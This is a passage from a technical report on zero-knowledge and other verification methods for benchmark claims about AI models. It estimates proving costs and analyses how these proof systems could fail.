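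Razzaq gives speeds from the repository's performance guide for three batch sizes. The last column and the batch times for 1 and 64 requests follow from those speeds:

| Requests proved together | Tokens per second | Time for the batch | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 s | 59 s |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221–226 s | 9.2 s |
| 64 | 123.31 | 531 s | 8.3 s |

According to the guide, the result for 64 requests is unreliable on cards with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the result for 24 requests better represents normal use.

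These times fit a fixed cost of about 52 seconds per batch plus 7 seconds per request. For 64 requests, this predicts 500 seconds, close to the measured 531. The fixed part is presumably work on the weights, which all the requests in a batch share. Proving 24 requests together spreads those 52 seconds over all 24, which is 6.4 times as fast as proving them one at a time. Larger batches gain little more, because the 7 seconds per request already make up most of the time.

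Batching also makes customers wait longer. A request proved alone could have its proof after a minute, while a batch of 24 takes almost four minutes, plus the time to collect the other requests. This is fine for a benchmark, where all the questions are available at once, but slow for someone who wants to check an answer before acting on it.

These speeds include all the tokens in a request, even those in the prompt. The main benchmark checks one token per request, so a batch of 24 proved only 24 generated tokens in 221 seconds. The speeds are more meaningful with the optional setting that checks whole replies. If each request had a 900-token prompt and a 124-token reply, for example, the prover would cover about 13 reply tokens per second.

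Each request has its own 18.78-megabyte proof, so a batch of 24 produces about 450 megabytes of proofs. The text is perhaps 4 kilobytes per request, several thousand times smaller than the proof.

Verification needs no graphics card and takes 17 seconds on 24 threads or 21 seconds on one, according to Help Net Security. The extra threads hardly help with a single proof, but an auditor with many proofs can check one on each thread. At 21 seconds each, the 24 proofs in a batch take 504 seconds of processor time. Three threads can therefore keep up with one H100, if running the checks in parallel doesn't slow them down.

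### How much work proving adds to ordinary inference

Anthropic's team also measured the proving overhead against a baseline of an 8-bit version of Maverick running on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as this baseline across the runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The ratio is higher under heavy load because vLLM is more efficient when it processes more requests together.

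Proving a request in a batch of 24 takes 9.2 seconds, which is 72 times the GPU time vLLM needs for the same text, about an eighth of a second. Verification takes 17 seconds, also much longer than running the model. A customer who had the weights and the eight H100s would do better to rerun the model, so the proof is useful to those who have neither.

Enter.co's *FlashProve* describes the baseline as serving the model without proofs, but Ticong specifies that vLLM was processing prompts. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once but has to generate its reply one token at a time, which usually takes much more GPU time per token. The prover handles prompt and reply together in one pass, so proving overhead could be well below 72 for a service that mostly generates long replies.

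Other choices in the test lower the ratio. It is measured on batches, and a request proved alone takes 6.4 times as long, which would raise the ratio to roughly 460. It also counts only GPU time, leaving out the 24 processor cores and 290 gigabytes of main memory that the prover uses. The one-time work of committing to the weights isn't included either, but it is negligible when spread over millions of requests.

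Even so, an overhead of 72 to 94 times is low by historical standards. Sun and colleagues didn't report the overhead for zkLLM, but it can be estimated. Running a model with 13 billion weights on 2,048 tokens takes about 53 trillion operations. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion per second, so inference takes at least 0.17 seconds and in practice perhaps 0.4. The 803-second proof therefore took around 2,000 times as long as the inference, and possibly more. Song's overheads of 103 to about 1,000 times were for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

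All of FlashProve's figures come from Anthropic's own tests, and the press reports repeat them. But the code is available under the Apache 2.0 licence and anyone can download the weights, so a group with one H100 could repeat the main test in an afternoon. The group would have to solve any problems itself, because Anthropic labels the repository an unmaintained research artifact.

### VerInf and Attestable

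VerInf is the only other system with a reported time for Llama 4 Maverick. Infobae reports, citing Anthropic, that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, or 51 seconds per token. FlashProve is about 5,700 times faster in batches of 24 and about 900 times faster on a single request. The single-request figure is the fairer comparison, unless VerInf also proved several requests together.

Because both systems proved the same model, the number of weights doesn't explain the gap. A factor of 900 is also too large to come from a difference between two graphics cards, so most of it must come from the protocol and the software, unless VerInf ran on an ordinary processor. VerInf's developers still need to confirm the figure, since a team that tests a competitor's system has little reason to tune it.

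The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second, about half to two thirds of FlashProve's speed. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company launched in August 2026 with $20 million in seed funding and describes its results, from one H100, as "alpha". Its 16,000-token window is 16 times as long as FlashProve's, which would be a considerable advantage because benchmark questions with worked examples and long reasoning often exceed 1,024 tokens.

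Attestable used a different model from Maverick and hasn't published its code. If its model has fewer active weights than Maverick's 17 billion, the system does less work for each token, so the speeds can't be compared directly. Without the code, outsiders also can't check whether its proofs cover every step of the calculation. Until they can, Attestable's figures are much weaker evidence than those of the open systems.

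### Where the gains came from

Tokens per second is a poor measure for comparing models of different sizes. It is somewhat fairer to multiply the number of tokens by the number of weights that each token uses, and divide by the proving time:

| System and model | Active weights × tokens, per second |
|---|---|
| zkLLM, 125 million weights | 3.5 billion |
| zkLLM, Llama 2, 13 billion | 33 billion |
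| FlashProve, one request | 300 billion |
| Sable, Qwen3, 32 billion | 1,100 billion |
| FlashProve, 24 requests | 1,900 billion |

By this measure, FlashProve in batches is 57 times faster than zkLLM was on Llama 2. Several changes contributed, and their shares can be estimated roughly:

- **Batching** accounts for a factor of about 3.6. zkLLM's text had 2,048 tokens, as many as two FlashProve requests, which would take about 66 seconds by the pattern above. Going from 2 requests to 24 provides the rest of FlashProve's speed.
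- **Hardware** probably accounts for a factor of about 2, since an H100 can move data from its memory roughly twice as fast as the A100 that Sun and colleagues used.
- **Algorithms and number formats** account for the remaining factor of about 8. FlashProve replaces slow elliptic-curve operations with hashing, calculates in a 64-bit field instead of a 254-bit one, and uses coarser weights.

Sparsity also affects the comparison, because the measure counts only active weights. If proving time rose in proportion to active weights, FlashProve would prove about 5 tokens per second on a dense model of Maverick's size. The real slowdown could be smaller, because in *Sable*'s tests a sparse model saved much less proving time than its share of active weights would suggest. For the same reason, the measure favors provers tested on dense models, and the small gap between Sable's result and FlashProve's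 doesn't mean the two systems are about equally good. Sable also avoids the work of hiding the weights.

Some of the gains in proving speed came from accepting larger proofs. ZKML's proof of GPT-2 is 7.8 kilobytes, and zkLLM's proof of Llama 2 is 188 kilobytes. FlashProve's is 100 times larger than zkLLM's and takes four times as long to verify, although it covers half as many tokens. For a benchmark of 10,000 questions with one request each, FlashProve's proofs would fill 188 gigabytes, close to the size of the four-bit model. An auditor can easily store that much, but the operators of a public leaderboard with hundreds of entries would probably want developers to merge their proofs first, which takes additional proving time.

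According to Enter.co, Anthropic says that its AI model Claude produced FlashProve's algorithmic improvements by finding new ways to apply tools from the cryptographic literature. Infobae and Ticong describe a smaller role, in which Claude helped to optimise the system. Other teams have access to similar AI tools, so the record of 110 tokens per second may not stand for long.

Arithmetic can't remove the remaining differences between rows. Attention takes more work per token as the text gets longer, so a speed measured at 1,024 tokens doesn't hold at 16,000. The number formats range from FlashProve's 4-bit weights to zkLLM's scale of 2¹⁶, and a coarser model is easier to prove but answers less like the original. Even "GPT-2" can mean a reduced version with 81 million weights, the small version with 124 million or the full one with 1.5 billion. A useful common test would fix one dense model,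 one mixture of experts, the text length, the permitted loss of accuracy and the graphics card, and require a complete reply with hidden weights. Nearly all the open systems could be tested this way, and a few days of computing would settle most of these comparisons.

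## The gap to evaluating a frontier model

FlashProve could already prove a simple benchmark for about $8. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 would take 2.6 hours to prove 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each padded to FlashProve's full window of 1,024 tokens. *Sable* cites a public price of $2.50 per hour for its own graphics card, an RTX PRO 6000. If an H100 costs about the same, the proofs would cost $6.50, and committing to the weights would add $1.60.

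The proofs take up 19 gigabytes. Checking them one at a time, at 17 seconds each, takes 4.7 hours, but an auditor who checks 24 at once, one per processor thread, could finish in about 15 minutes. Running the same questions without proofs takes about two minutes of GPU time and costs 9 cents. Adding proofs raises the cost 72-fold to $6.50, an amount few developers would notice.

Proving a full-size benchmark costs more but is still affordable. Proving MMLU's 14,042 test questions would take 36 hours, cost $91 and produce 264 gigabytes of proofs. MMLU is usually run with five worked examples before each question. In subjects such as history, where questions quote long passages, the examples alone can overflow FlashProve's window. The developer would have to leave the examples out, and the score would no longer be comparable with published ones.

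*Sable* gives a better estimate for whole written answers. GSM8K has 1,319 math problems, and a prompt with eight worked examples should fit into 4,096 tokens along with the answer. *Sable* proves four sequences of that length in 253 seconds on Qwen2.5-32B, so the whole benchmark would take 23 hours and cost $58. The proofs would fill 83 gigabytes, and one processor core could check them in two and a half hours. But *Sable* doesn't hide the weights, so this works only for open models.

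Merging the proofs would solve the storage problem. *Sable*'s cost model predicts that a first round of recursion would add about 10% to the proving time. So far the team has built the circuit for the hash function, but not the circuits for the rest of the verifier's arithmetic.

### Context length

FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens holds less than two pages of English text. Attestable claims a window of 16,000 tokens. Attestable's test model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, accepts 256,000, as noze points out, and Llama 4 Maverick accepts a million.

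Closing this gap takes more than adding hardware in proportion to the text, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. *Sable* needs 253 seconds to prove four sequences of 4,096 tokens, but 398 seconds for one sequence of 16,384. Both contain the same number of tokens, but the long sequence has four times as many comparisons. If *a* is the time for attention in the four short sequences and *b* is the time for everything else, then

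> *a* + *b* = 253 and 4*a* + *b* = 398

This gives *a* = 48 and *b* = 205, so attention takes 193 of the 398 seconds at 16,384 tokens. Each doubling of the length doubles the other work and quadruples the attention work. The table extends this pattern to longer texts:

| Tokens in one sequence | Attention | Everything else | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (in a batch of four) | 12 s | 51 s | 63 s | $0.04 |
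| 16,384 | 193 s | 205 s | 398 s | $0.28 |
| 50,000 | 30 min | 10 min | 40 min | $1.70 |
| 256,000 | 13 h | 53 min | 14 h | $35 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.3 days | 3.5 h | 8.4 days | $510 |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and *Sable* can't yet prove inference on texts that long. Its prover ran out of memory on a 96-gigabyte card with a sequence of 32,000 tokens. Models in which most layers attend only to nearby tokens would need less time than the table shows.

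Attestable reports a similar slowdown on long sequences, from 77 tokens per second on four sequences of 4,000 tokens to 53 on one sequence of 16,000. The long sequence therefore takes 1.45 times as long as the four short ones, compared with 1.57 times for *Sable*. Attestable also reports proofs of 4 to 8 megabytes and verification in less than a second. If these figures are correct, proofs this small would remove much of the storage problem, but the company has not named its proof system or published a security analysis.

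Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. If each of the 1,000 benchmark questions came with 50,000 reasoning tokens, FlashProve would need 126 hours at its current speed and cost $316. It couldn't keep up that speed, because attention is only a small part of the work at 1,024 tokens, but in the table it makes the 50,000-token proof take about four times as long as the other work alone. With the same slowdown, FlashProve would need about 490 hours, or $1,200. This is a rough estimate, since Maverick's attention differs from Qwen's.

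Song claims to have reduced the growth of attention work by a factor of more than 100, using a commitment to the keys and values of each request. But the design's rounding tolerance gives a cheating provider more room to skip computation at long contexts. In a test on a 4-billion-parameter model, ignoring tokens with very low attention weights could save 12–15% of the computation at 4,000 tokens and 34–55% at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, with outputs still within the tolerance. Recording one more number per attention step lowered these savings to 6–8% and 19–37%. Skipping these tokens changes each output by no more than rounding would, so it matters more to a customer paying for full attention than to someone reading a benchmark score.

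### Larger and dense models

Developers of closed frontier models rarely publish parameter counts, so any estimate has to start from a guess. This one assumes a mixture of experts with 2 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them used for each token, which is five times Maverick's total and about six times its active share. If FlashProve's fixed 52 seconds per batch grow in proportion to the total parameters and its 7 seconds per request in proportion to the active ones, a batch of 24 would take about 1,300 seconds. The 1,000 short questions would then take 15 hours and cost $38. The prover would also need roughly 1.5 terabytes of main memory, which large servers have.

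For a dense model, *Sable*'s measurements on Qwen2.5-32B are the best guide. At its fastest, *Sable* takes 0.48 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. At this rate, it would prove about 5 tokens per second for a dense model with 400 billion parameters, and the 1,000 questions would take 55 hours and cost $137. Relative to inference, proving takes no longer for dense models than for sparse ones. *Sable*'s proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving software takes for the same text. Compared with ordinary 8-bit serving software, the factor is about 90, close to FlashProve's factor at the heaviest load tested.

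Model size is a smaller obstacle than context length, because proving time grows about sixfold for a model six times as large but can grow up to 36-fold for a text six times as long.

### Images, audio and tools

The language-model proofs described so far cover only text, but many frontier models also accept images. A separate encoder network cuts each image into patches and converts them into lists of numbers, which the language model processes like tokens. The cryptography should carry over, because the encoder uses the same kinds of operations as the rest of the network and provers have handled image classifiers since 2021. Audio encoders work similarly.

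Images and recordings also need preparation, such as decompression and resizing, before they reach the encoder. Two programs can resize the same picture slightly differently, so the claim has to specify the exact program. Song's design includes the bytes of each media file and the version of the preparation software in the public request. The verifier can prepare public pictures itself, so the prover has to prove the preparation only when the benchmark is private. FlashProve's window would still be too small for many questions with images, because a single image can take hundreds of tokens.

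Agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools, produce the longest texts. If an agent's software only adds to the transcript, one pass over the finished transcript covers every step. An agent that takes 100 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each would end with 200,000 tokens. Based on the pattern for Qwen2.5-32B, one pass would take about 9 hours and cost $22, while proving each step separately would take about 300 hours. But agent software often summarises or deletes old text when the window fills up. After each change, the model reads a different text, so the prover has to start another pass.

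### Keeping the architecture secret

A developer that used FlashProve would have to publish its model's architecture, including the number of layers, the width and the number of experts. Companies that keep their weights secret often keep these details secret too, and lower GPU prices would not make up for revealing them.

Even if the description of a model's architecture is encrypted, a proof could reveal the architecture through its size, when it arrives, how long it waited in a queue and whether it failed, according to Song. All of these must be the same for every architecture the system is meant to hide, so the prover has to pad its work to a public upper limit. If a model has 60 layers and the limit is 100, the prover does about two thirds more work than necessary. Song has postponed hiding which of several different architectures a model uses.

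A developer could instead show the architecture and the proofs only to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. This protects the trade secret, but the public then has to trust the auditor, which is what the proof was supposed to avoid.

### Which evaluations are affordable now

| Evaluation | Model | GPU-hours | Cost | Can a published prover do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 short multiple-choice questions | Llama 4 Maverick | 2.6 | $6.50 | yes |
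| MMLU without worked examples | Llama 4 Maverick | 36 | $91 | yes, for questions that fit |
| GSM8K with complete answers | Qwen2.5-32B | 23 | $58 | yes, without hiding the weights |
| 1,000 problems of 16,384 tokens | Qwen2.5-32B | 110 | $276 | yes, without hiding the weights |
| 1,000 problems of 50,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-32B | 670 | $1,700 | no |
| 1,000 agent tasks of a million tokens | Qwen2.5-32B | 203,000 | $507,000 | no |

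These are estimates from published speeds, and nobody has reported proving a complete benchmark on a model of this size. They still show that proving results on short-answer benchmarks is affordable today. A developer of a closed frontier model would first need to adapt FlashProve to its own architecture, publish that architecture and test an integer version of its model. The engineers' time for this work would cost far more than the proofs.

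Long reasoning is affordable in principle, but no published prover can handle it yet. The developer can reduce the cost by committing to all its answers and then proving a random tenth of them. This would cost about $170 for 1,000 questions of 50,000 tokens each. If all 100 checks succeeded, an auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the answers were false.

Zero-knowledge proofs are not yet practical for agent evaluations with a million tokens per task, so these evaluations need a different kind of evidence for now. Sampling would lower the cost to about $50,000, but each task would still need more than a week of GPU time, far more memory than the card used in *Sable* has, and another pass whenever the agent's software edits the transcript.

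### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run software in a protected environment and sign a statement about what they loaded. For a benchmark, that software could hash the weights and the questions, run the model, grade the answers, and put the hashes and the score in the signed statement. The model runs in its usual number format at close to its normal speed, so there is no extra proving work for long reasoning or images.

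The public must then trust the chip. According to Song, this means trusting the manufacturer's secret keys, the firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through timing or power use. Nvidia's documentation, according to noze, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the H100's protection. This exclusion matters more for a benchmark than for ordinary cloud computing, where the customer wants protection from outsiders and the operator's staff. When a benchmark score is disputed, the developer is the suspect and may have the chip in its own building.

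Existing systems also serve other purposes. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on protecting model weights and users' data. According to noze, a security chip in that scheme measures every stage of a server's start-up, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements match. A Google service that noze describes attests servers with Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, although Song argues that attestation doesn't extend to TPUs. Google compares the attestation results with internal reference values, so an outsider can't use the results to find out which model is running.

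Trusted hardware is good enough for a benchmark claim if an independent data centre runs the machines and the hash of the evaluation software is public. On the developer's own machines, it is good enough only if the score isn't valuable enough to motivate a physical attack on a chip. For long agent evaluations of closed models, trusted hardware is the most practical option unless the developer is willing to hand over the weights.

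### Rerunning the model

Someone who has the weights and the hardware can rerun the benchmark, which costs about 9 cents for the 1,000 short questions. If the model is open, they can do this without the developer.

The developer of a closed model has to give the weights to an evaluator it trusts, such as a government institute. The evaluator checks that the weights match the published commitment, runs the benchmark and signs the score. Everyone else has to trust that the evaluator is honest, competent and able to keep the weights safe. The evaluator can use the ordinary floating-point model, because a score doesn't depend on reproducing every token exactly.

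Checking an individual reply this way is harder because the evaluator's own run may round numbers differently. TOPLOC, one of the fingerprinting methods, therefore allows small differences between the two runs.

A rerun doesn't cover the replies that customers get later, so it works well combined with proofs. The evaluator runs the expensive benchmark, and the developer makes zero-knowledge proofs only for randomly chosen customer replies. FlashProve could prove 72 short replies in 11 minutes for about 50 cents, which would give a 97.5% chance of catching a provider that swaps the model for 5% of replies. Both the evaluator and the developer would have to use the integer version.

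### Disputes between competing servers

In refereed delegation, two servers run the same computation. If they give the same answer, the customer accepts it. If their answers differ, a referee finds the first step where their calculations diverge and repeats only that step.

Suppose the calculation has eight steps. Both servers commit to their results after each step, and the referee first compares the results after step 4. If they match, the dispute is in the second half, so the referee compares the results after step 6. If those differ, it compares the results after step 5. If those match, the error must be in step 6, and the referee recalculates that step to see which server is wrong. Finding the step takes three comparisons in this example and would take 30 in a calculation with a billion steps.

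*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents such a protocol for neural networks. At least one of the two servers must be honest. Both need the weights, and their arithmetic must match exactly, or rounding differences could cause a dispute between two honest servers.

This suits an open model that several companies host. A benchmark organiser could buy the same answers from two of them and pay a referee only when they disagree. A closed model usually has no independent second server. Two cloud companies hosting it might qualify, but only if the developer can't control what both of them run. If the developer gave both companies the same false weights, their answers would match and no one would call the referee, so the servers must also check the weights against the published commitment.

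### Commitments with random openings

Anchuri and colleagues also propose a much faster proof for a single server. The provider commits to all the internal values of an inference in a Merkle tree, and the verifier checks a random path through the network, from the output back to the input.

Take a network with the inputs 2 and 4 and two hidden values:

> *h*₁ = 3 · 2 + 5 · 4 = 26, *h*₂ = 2 + 4 = 6, output = *h*₁ + 2*h*₂ = 38

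1. The provider commits to the values 26, 6 and 38.
2. The verifier asks for the output and everything that feeds into it, and checks that 26 + 2 · 6 = 38.
3. It picks one of the two hidden values at random, say *h*₁, and asks for its inputs and weights.
4. It checks that 3 · 2 + 5 · 4 = 26. The inputs are public, so the path ends here.

If the provider ran a different model, most of the hidden values won't fit the committed weights, and almost any path will expose the mismatch. The verifier has to follow a path, rather than check single values at random, because a swapped model's effects appear mainly in the late layers. Anchuri and colleagues found that a single-value check in an early layer would probably pass even if the final output was wrong.

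The provider only hashes its values and opens a few of them, so proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The proofs are somewhat larger than those of earlier systems. In each of the 32 layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the provider opens roughly 23,000 internal values and as many weights for one path. At two bytes each, that is about 3 megabytes in total, not counting the Merkle hashes.

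In experiments on ResNet-18 image classifiers and Llama 2, the test always distinguished between models that behaved very differently. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge internal values in several ways, such as working backwards from the desired output, and the test caught these attempts. But their theory covers only a provider that uses a model with substantially different behaviour.

A developer could change a few benchmark answers more subtly by altering a single intermediate value for each one. In the small example, it could raise *h*₁ from 26 to 27 and report an output of 39. The check in step 2 would pass, because 27 + 2 · 6 = 39, and the verifier would notice the change only if it then picked *h*₁. In a layer with 4,096 values, checking a single path would find one altered value about once in 4,096 attempts. If the developer altered one value for each of 50 questions, checking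 one path per question would catch it only about 1% of the time. The verifier could reject unusually large values or check more paths, but nobody has shown how many paths a benchmark would need.

The openings also reveal weights. Each path reveals one row of every weight matrix it passes through, so about 9,400 random paths would reveal 90% of a matrix with 4,096 rows. A benchmark of 1,000 questions with ten paths each would open 10,000. Anchuri and colleagues discuss ways to add zero knowledge, but until someone builds one, a developer that keeps its weights secret could show these proofs only to an auditor it would trust with the weights.

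Random openings are therefore most useful for open models run on someone else's servers. They let a benchmark organiser without a GPU check that the host ran the advertised model, and repeated checks will very likely catch a swapped model. They are not enough when the developer reports its own score and could gain by changing a few answers.

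## How far the proof system itself can be trusted

A zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematical assumptions, a written protocol and running code, and a flaw in any of these can let a false proof pass verification. It doesn't require trust in a chip manufacturer, as trusted hardware does, or in an evaluator, as a rerun does. Errors are more likely in the code, because some of it is only weeks old, while cryptographers have tried to break the main assumptions for decades.

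### Who knows the secret behind the setup

KZG commitments need a trusted setup, and whoever keeps the setup's secret number can cheat. Suppose the secret is 6 and the developer commits to the polynomial 3 + 2*t*. Modulo 17, the polynomial equals 15 at the secret point, and the commitment hides this value inside a point on an elliptic curve. To show that the polynomial equals 11 at *t* = 4, the prover supplies a number *q*, also hidden in a curve point, and the verifier checks that

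> 15 − 11 = *q* · (6 − 4)

An honest prover divides 2*t* − 8 by *t* − 4 to get *q* = 2, which doesn't require the secret. A prover who knows the secret can instead claim the false value 12 and solve 15 − 12 = *q* · 2 modulo 17. This gives *q* = 10, because 2 · 10 = 20, which is 3 modulo 17, so the false claim passes the check.

Many people can create the setup secret together, so that no one person can use it to forge proofs. For example, if one participant contributes the factor 2 and another the factor 3, the secret is 6, but neither of them knows it. A cheater would need every factor, so the setup is safe if at least one participant destroys theirs. A developer who ran the setup alone could forge a proof of any benchmark score, so customers should insist on a setup with outside participants. A leaked secret doesn't reveal the weights, because random masks still hide them.

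*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* avoids a trusted setup, as do hash-based systems such as FlashProve and *Sable*.

### Hash functions and security bits

Hash-based systems assume that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. FlashProve uses the hash function BLAKE2b and *Sable* uses BLAKE3. Hash functions designed for finite fields, such as Poseidon, are much easier to prove but newer. Their security also depends on how developers use them. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) analyses a Merkle tree that hashes its nodes with a shortened version of Poseidon2's internal scrambling step. Collisions in this node hash are easy to find, so Kim has to assume separately that nobody can fit two different leaves into the same place in the tree. *Sable* uses BLAKE3 even in its planned recursive proofs, which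 makes the circuits larger but avoids a second hash assumption.

The number of positions the verifier must open in the stretched list of weights can also depend on an assumption. For a code that doubles the length of the data, as *Sable*'s does, the best proven analysis gives about half a bit of security per opened position. Some systems have relied on a conjecture that would give a whole bit, which halves the number of openings, but *Sable* uses only proven bounds.

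A security level of 100 bits means that a cheating prover needs about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts to have a good chance of success. *Sable* claims an error of 2⁻¹⁰³, or 103 bits. A million machines, each computing a billion hashes per second, would need about 300 million years to compute 2¹⁰³ hashes. But 30 of the 103 bits come from a "proof of work", a puzzle that takes about a billion hashes to solve. An honest prover solves it once per proof, while a cheating prover must solve it again for every attempt. Without the puzzle, the opening step would guarantee only 73 bits, and the same machines could make 2⁷³ attempts in under four months.

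The other published figures are similar. *NanoZK*'s error of 3 × 10⁻³⁷ is about 121 bits. Song allows a total error of 2⁻⁴⁰ over 2⁶⁴ attempts, or about 104 bits. The variant with 153 checks allows an error of 2⁻²⁰ over 2³⁰ attempts, or 50 bits. This lower figure is acceptable only because an outside source chooses the blocks to check, so a provider can't retry in private.

### The idealised hash function

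The Fiat–Shamir transform lets a cheating prover privately retry individual rounds of a proof, as well as the whole proof. Suppose a protocol has 100 rounds, and a cheating prover passes each one with a probability of one half. A live verifier would accept the false claim with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If hashes supply the challenges, the prover can vary its message in each round until the challenge is favourable, which takes about two attempts per round. It can therefore finish the false proof after about 200 hashes.

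Designers have to show that a protocol stays sound when the prover can go back and try again. *Sable*'s error of 2⁻¹⁰³ is a "round-by-round" bound, which limits the prover's chance of cheating in each round. *Folding Custom Gates with Verifier Input* (2024) proves a similar property for a folding protocol, against a prover that can make a limited number of queries to the hash function.

These analyses treat the hash function as a *random oracle*, an imaginary function that returns a fresh random output for each new input, whereas a real hash function is a short public program. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that this idealisation can fail for some GKR-based protocols.

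Kim states every bound only for the interactive protocol, in which a verifier sends truly random challenges. *Sable* still uses the transform and states that its error bound applies in the random-oracle model. Neither choice makes a non-interactive proof safe without the random-oracle assumption. An evaluator that doesn't want to rely on this assumption can send its own challenges, but the result convinces only that evaluator. For a public benchmark score, the remaining risk seems acceptable if the protocol is public and other cryptographers have tried to break it.

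### Circuits with missing checks

An *under-constrained* circuit lacks an equation that it needs, so values that should fail still satisfy it. The grading of exact answers, for example, uses two equations:

> *g* = 1 − *d* · *e* and *d* · *g* = 0

In the benchmark with four questions, the two-weight model's third answer differed from the reference answer by *d* = −1, so its grade *g* should be 0. If a programmer forgets the second equation, the prover can set the helper number *e* to 0, which makes *g* equal to 1 and raises the model's score from 75% to 100%.

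More security bits don't help when a check is missing, because the verifier accepts the false score every time. As Kim puts it, a missing check proves a weaker statement "with probability one". An unnecessary check, by contrast, prevents honest provers from proving some true statements.

Ordinary tests can easily fail to reveal a missing check. An honest prover sets *g* to 0 for the wrong answer with or without the second equation, so every test with an honest prover passes. Kim gives an example from Merkle trees, where one constraint makes each hash in a path follow from the one before. Honestly prepared inputs always satisfy this constraint, so a theorem about such inputs would hold without it. An analysis has to allow arbitrary inputs to show that the circuit needs the constraint.

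Developers should therefore also test with dishonest provers. Song tried 14 kinds of cheating, and the verifier rejected all of them. Such tests cover only the kinds of cheating the tester thought of. *Sable* goes further with a mathematical argument that each building block of its circuit has exactly one output that satisfies the constraints. This argument applies to the code only if the code contains the same constraints as the paper.

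Soundness errors also occur in deployed systems. The audit firm zkSecurity (2025) described one, called "Phantom Challenge", in the ZK ElGamal proof program of the Solana blockchain. The firm has also published a method for finding under-constrained circuits automatically.

A dishonest developer could even leave a check out of the circuit on purpose. In the attestations of South and colleagues, customers use a verification key specific to one circuit, and they can't tell from the key whether that circuit is missing a check. An auditor should rebuild the key from a published description of the circuit instead of accepting the developer's copy.

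### The EZKL audit

Trail of Bits' *Zkonduit EZKL* (March 2025) reports a cryptography review of EZKL that took 11 weeks of work. Zkonduit, which develops EZKL, says the audit covered version 21.0.0. EZKL's *Security* page still describes the tool as unaudited, which is probably out of date. An audit of this length is good evidence for that version, but later changes to the code need their own review.

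EZKL's documentation recommends caution because few projects have used such proofs in production, and it advises developers to examine the whole system around the proof. For example, a developer shouldn't use a neural network's output to identify its input, because neural networks make poor hash functions. The two-weight model gives 26 on both (2, 4) and (7, 1). In a large network, an attacker can find inputs that give the same output by adjusting them gradually, so the statement being proved needs to include a proper hash of the input.

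### FlashProve's proofs in Lean

A mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Besides the proofs about its protocol, FlashProve's team wrote a verifier in Lean and published it with the prover and the fast C++ verifier. Help Net Security describes how the team checked each part:

| Part of FlashProve | How the team checked it | What an undetected error could do |
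|---|---|---|
| Protocol in Lean | machine-checked proofs of completeness, soundness and zero knowledge | make the proofs apply to the wrong claim |
| Lean verifier | a proof that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers | little, if the definitions are right |
| C++ verifier | comparison with the Lean verifier on test proofs | let a false proof pass |
| Prover | no formal checks, so it needs an ordinary code audit | reveal weights, or fail to produce a proof |

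The Lean verifier is too slow for daily use and serves as a reference. It agreed with the C++ verifier on every test proof, but an error might appear only with an unusual input that nobody tested, and Infobae reports that the C++ code has no formal guarantee. Customers can reduce the risk by using the C++ verifier for routine checks and the Lean verifier for disputed proofs, since speed matters much less when a court or regulator has only one proof to check.

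An error in the prover threatens secrecy but not soundness, because a correct verifier rejects bad proofs no matter what software made them. If a faulty random-number generator repeats a mask in two proofs, anyone who sees both can calculate a secret weight, as the extractor in the first section did. Both proofs are valid, so verification wouldn't detect the fault. The developer therefore has the strongest reason to audit the prover.

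Anthropic's team warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match. Someone has to check by hand that the Lean statements match the intended claims, and the repository includes an interactive visualizer to help. According to Infobae, the team included statements that people can audit because Claude had contributed to the optimisation.

### Errors in formal statements

A formal statement can easily be wrong, as the company Succinct found when it used Claude to formalise VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to hash-based proofs. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* (Dalal) reports that Lean exposed an error in about 30 pages of unreviewed mathematics. The VEIL paper had claimed that imitations of one protocol's proofs were identical to real ones, but they differ very slightly, so the protocol is only statistically zero-knowledge. The error made no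 practical difference.

The definitions and theorem statements caused more trouble than the proofs. Claude repeatedly swapped "for every" and "there is", which changes a claim as much as replacing "for every lock there is a key that opens it" with "there is a key that opens every lock". Claude also defined cheating provers without some of the information that a real cheater would have. Lean accepts a correct proof about such a weakened attacker, so only a careful reader can catch the mistake. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions themselves and leave only the proofs to the AI model. The project took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with the usual factor of 10.

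Kim describes a subtler gap. One machine-checked bound, used with the obvious choice of polynomial, doesn't limit the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, because the verifier evaluates a different polynomial at a random point. The two polynomials have the same values at all combinations of zeros and ones, but not at that point. Kim proves the missing step on paper.

A formal proof can also depend on *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. If the axioms contradict each other, anything can be proved from them. The Ethereum Foundation examined the Lean proofs for SP1, Succinct's system for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly, and found four explicit axioms. One is that a feature of the processor model is switched off.

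Song labels each technical claim as proved in Lean, proved on paper, assumed, measured, estimated or open. This makes this kind of review easier, because a reader can quickly see what Lean covers, such as round-by-round soundness, and what is still open. Other developers should use the same labels. Song's 696 Lean declarations use only standard axioms and contain no unfinished proofs.

### Connecting the proofs to the code

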